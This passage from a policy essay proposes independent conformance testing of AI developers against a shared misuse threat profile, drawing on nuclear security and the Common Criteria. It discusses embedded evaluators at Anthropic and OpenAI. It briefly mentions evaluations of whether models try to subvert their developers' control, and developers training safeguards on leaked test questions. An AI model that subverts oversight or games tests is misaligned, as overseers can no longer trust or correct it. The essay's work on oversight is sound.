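Developers that don't adopt the profile would limit it more than any drafting problem. Governments could require their suppliers to meet it through purchasing rules, and could require the same of companies operating in their country by law. Makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not meet this profile because they can't close a user's account. They would need a profile with the same threats but different requirements, such as removing dangerous knowledge before release or withholding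 the weights of a model that fails evaluation.

If a capable model were available without safeguards, many attackers would use it instead, and the shared profile would prevent less harm regardless of the voting rule. The profile could still describe this gap and identify who is responsible for closing it. The NRC, for example, left airborne attacks out of the design basis threat because it considered them mainly the federal government's responsibility. It worked with the aviation authority on the threat and still required plants to have readily available measures to limit the damage. For downloadable models, the equivalent might be government rules on release and better defences for hospitals and laboratories.

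### Who would test conformance?

The outside assessors that AI companies admitted in late 2026 are the obvious candidates. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access to the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The update also names Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as evaluators. Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

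The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not about misuse. METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and did. METR's earlier reviews had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) notes that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

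Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, even with better access, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the most serious for a conformance test, because a developer could end the arrangement after a bad result. A Common Criteria vendor can also change laboratories, but it still needs a certificate from a national body.

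OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September the company published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It describes their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Work on safeguards could bear on misuse, but two of the published plans have other aims:

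- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months on whether models try to subvert the company's control over them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, without payment.

Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It may also ask for redactions, and it bars publication of results on models it uses only internally. Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

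Critics noted that these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not keep the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

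OpenAI is right with respect to the choice of threats. Transluce will use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe its working conditions as an assessor, but that standard does not specify which attackers a developer must stop. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) makes a related argument about loss of control, that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or refute developers' safety claims, again for models that act against their developers.

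A misuse profile would supply the standardised claim. Misuse is also easier to start with than loss of control, because testers can play a human attacker. But the profile should not replace open-ended access. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, told followers that embedded auditing fails if auditors are "hired to do a specific job". Testing against a list is such a job, so someone must also look for what the list omits.

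The licensing of testers could follow the Common Criteria, except that a national body, such as an AI security institute, would assign testers to each developer so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Developers would pay into a common fund, since an unpaid pilot could not run tests with 180 chemists. A developer could redact methods and trade secrets, but not the verdict on each threat.

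Developers must not see the test questions in advance either. At one nuclear plant, GAO observed a lapse in the secrecy of a planned mock attack that may have helped the guards perform better. An AI developer with leaked questions could train its safeguards to block exactly those questions. Testers would need new questions for each round and enough ongoing access to retest whenever the developer changed the model.
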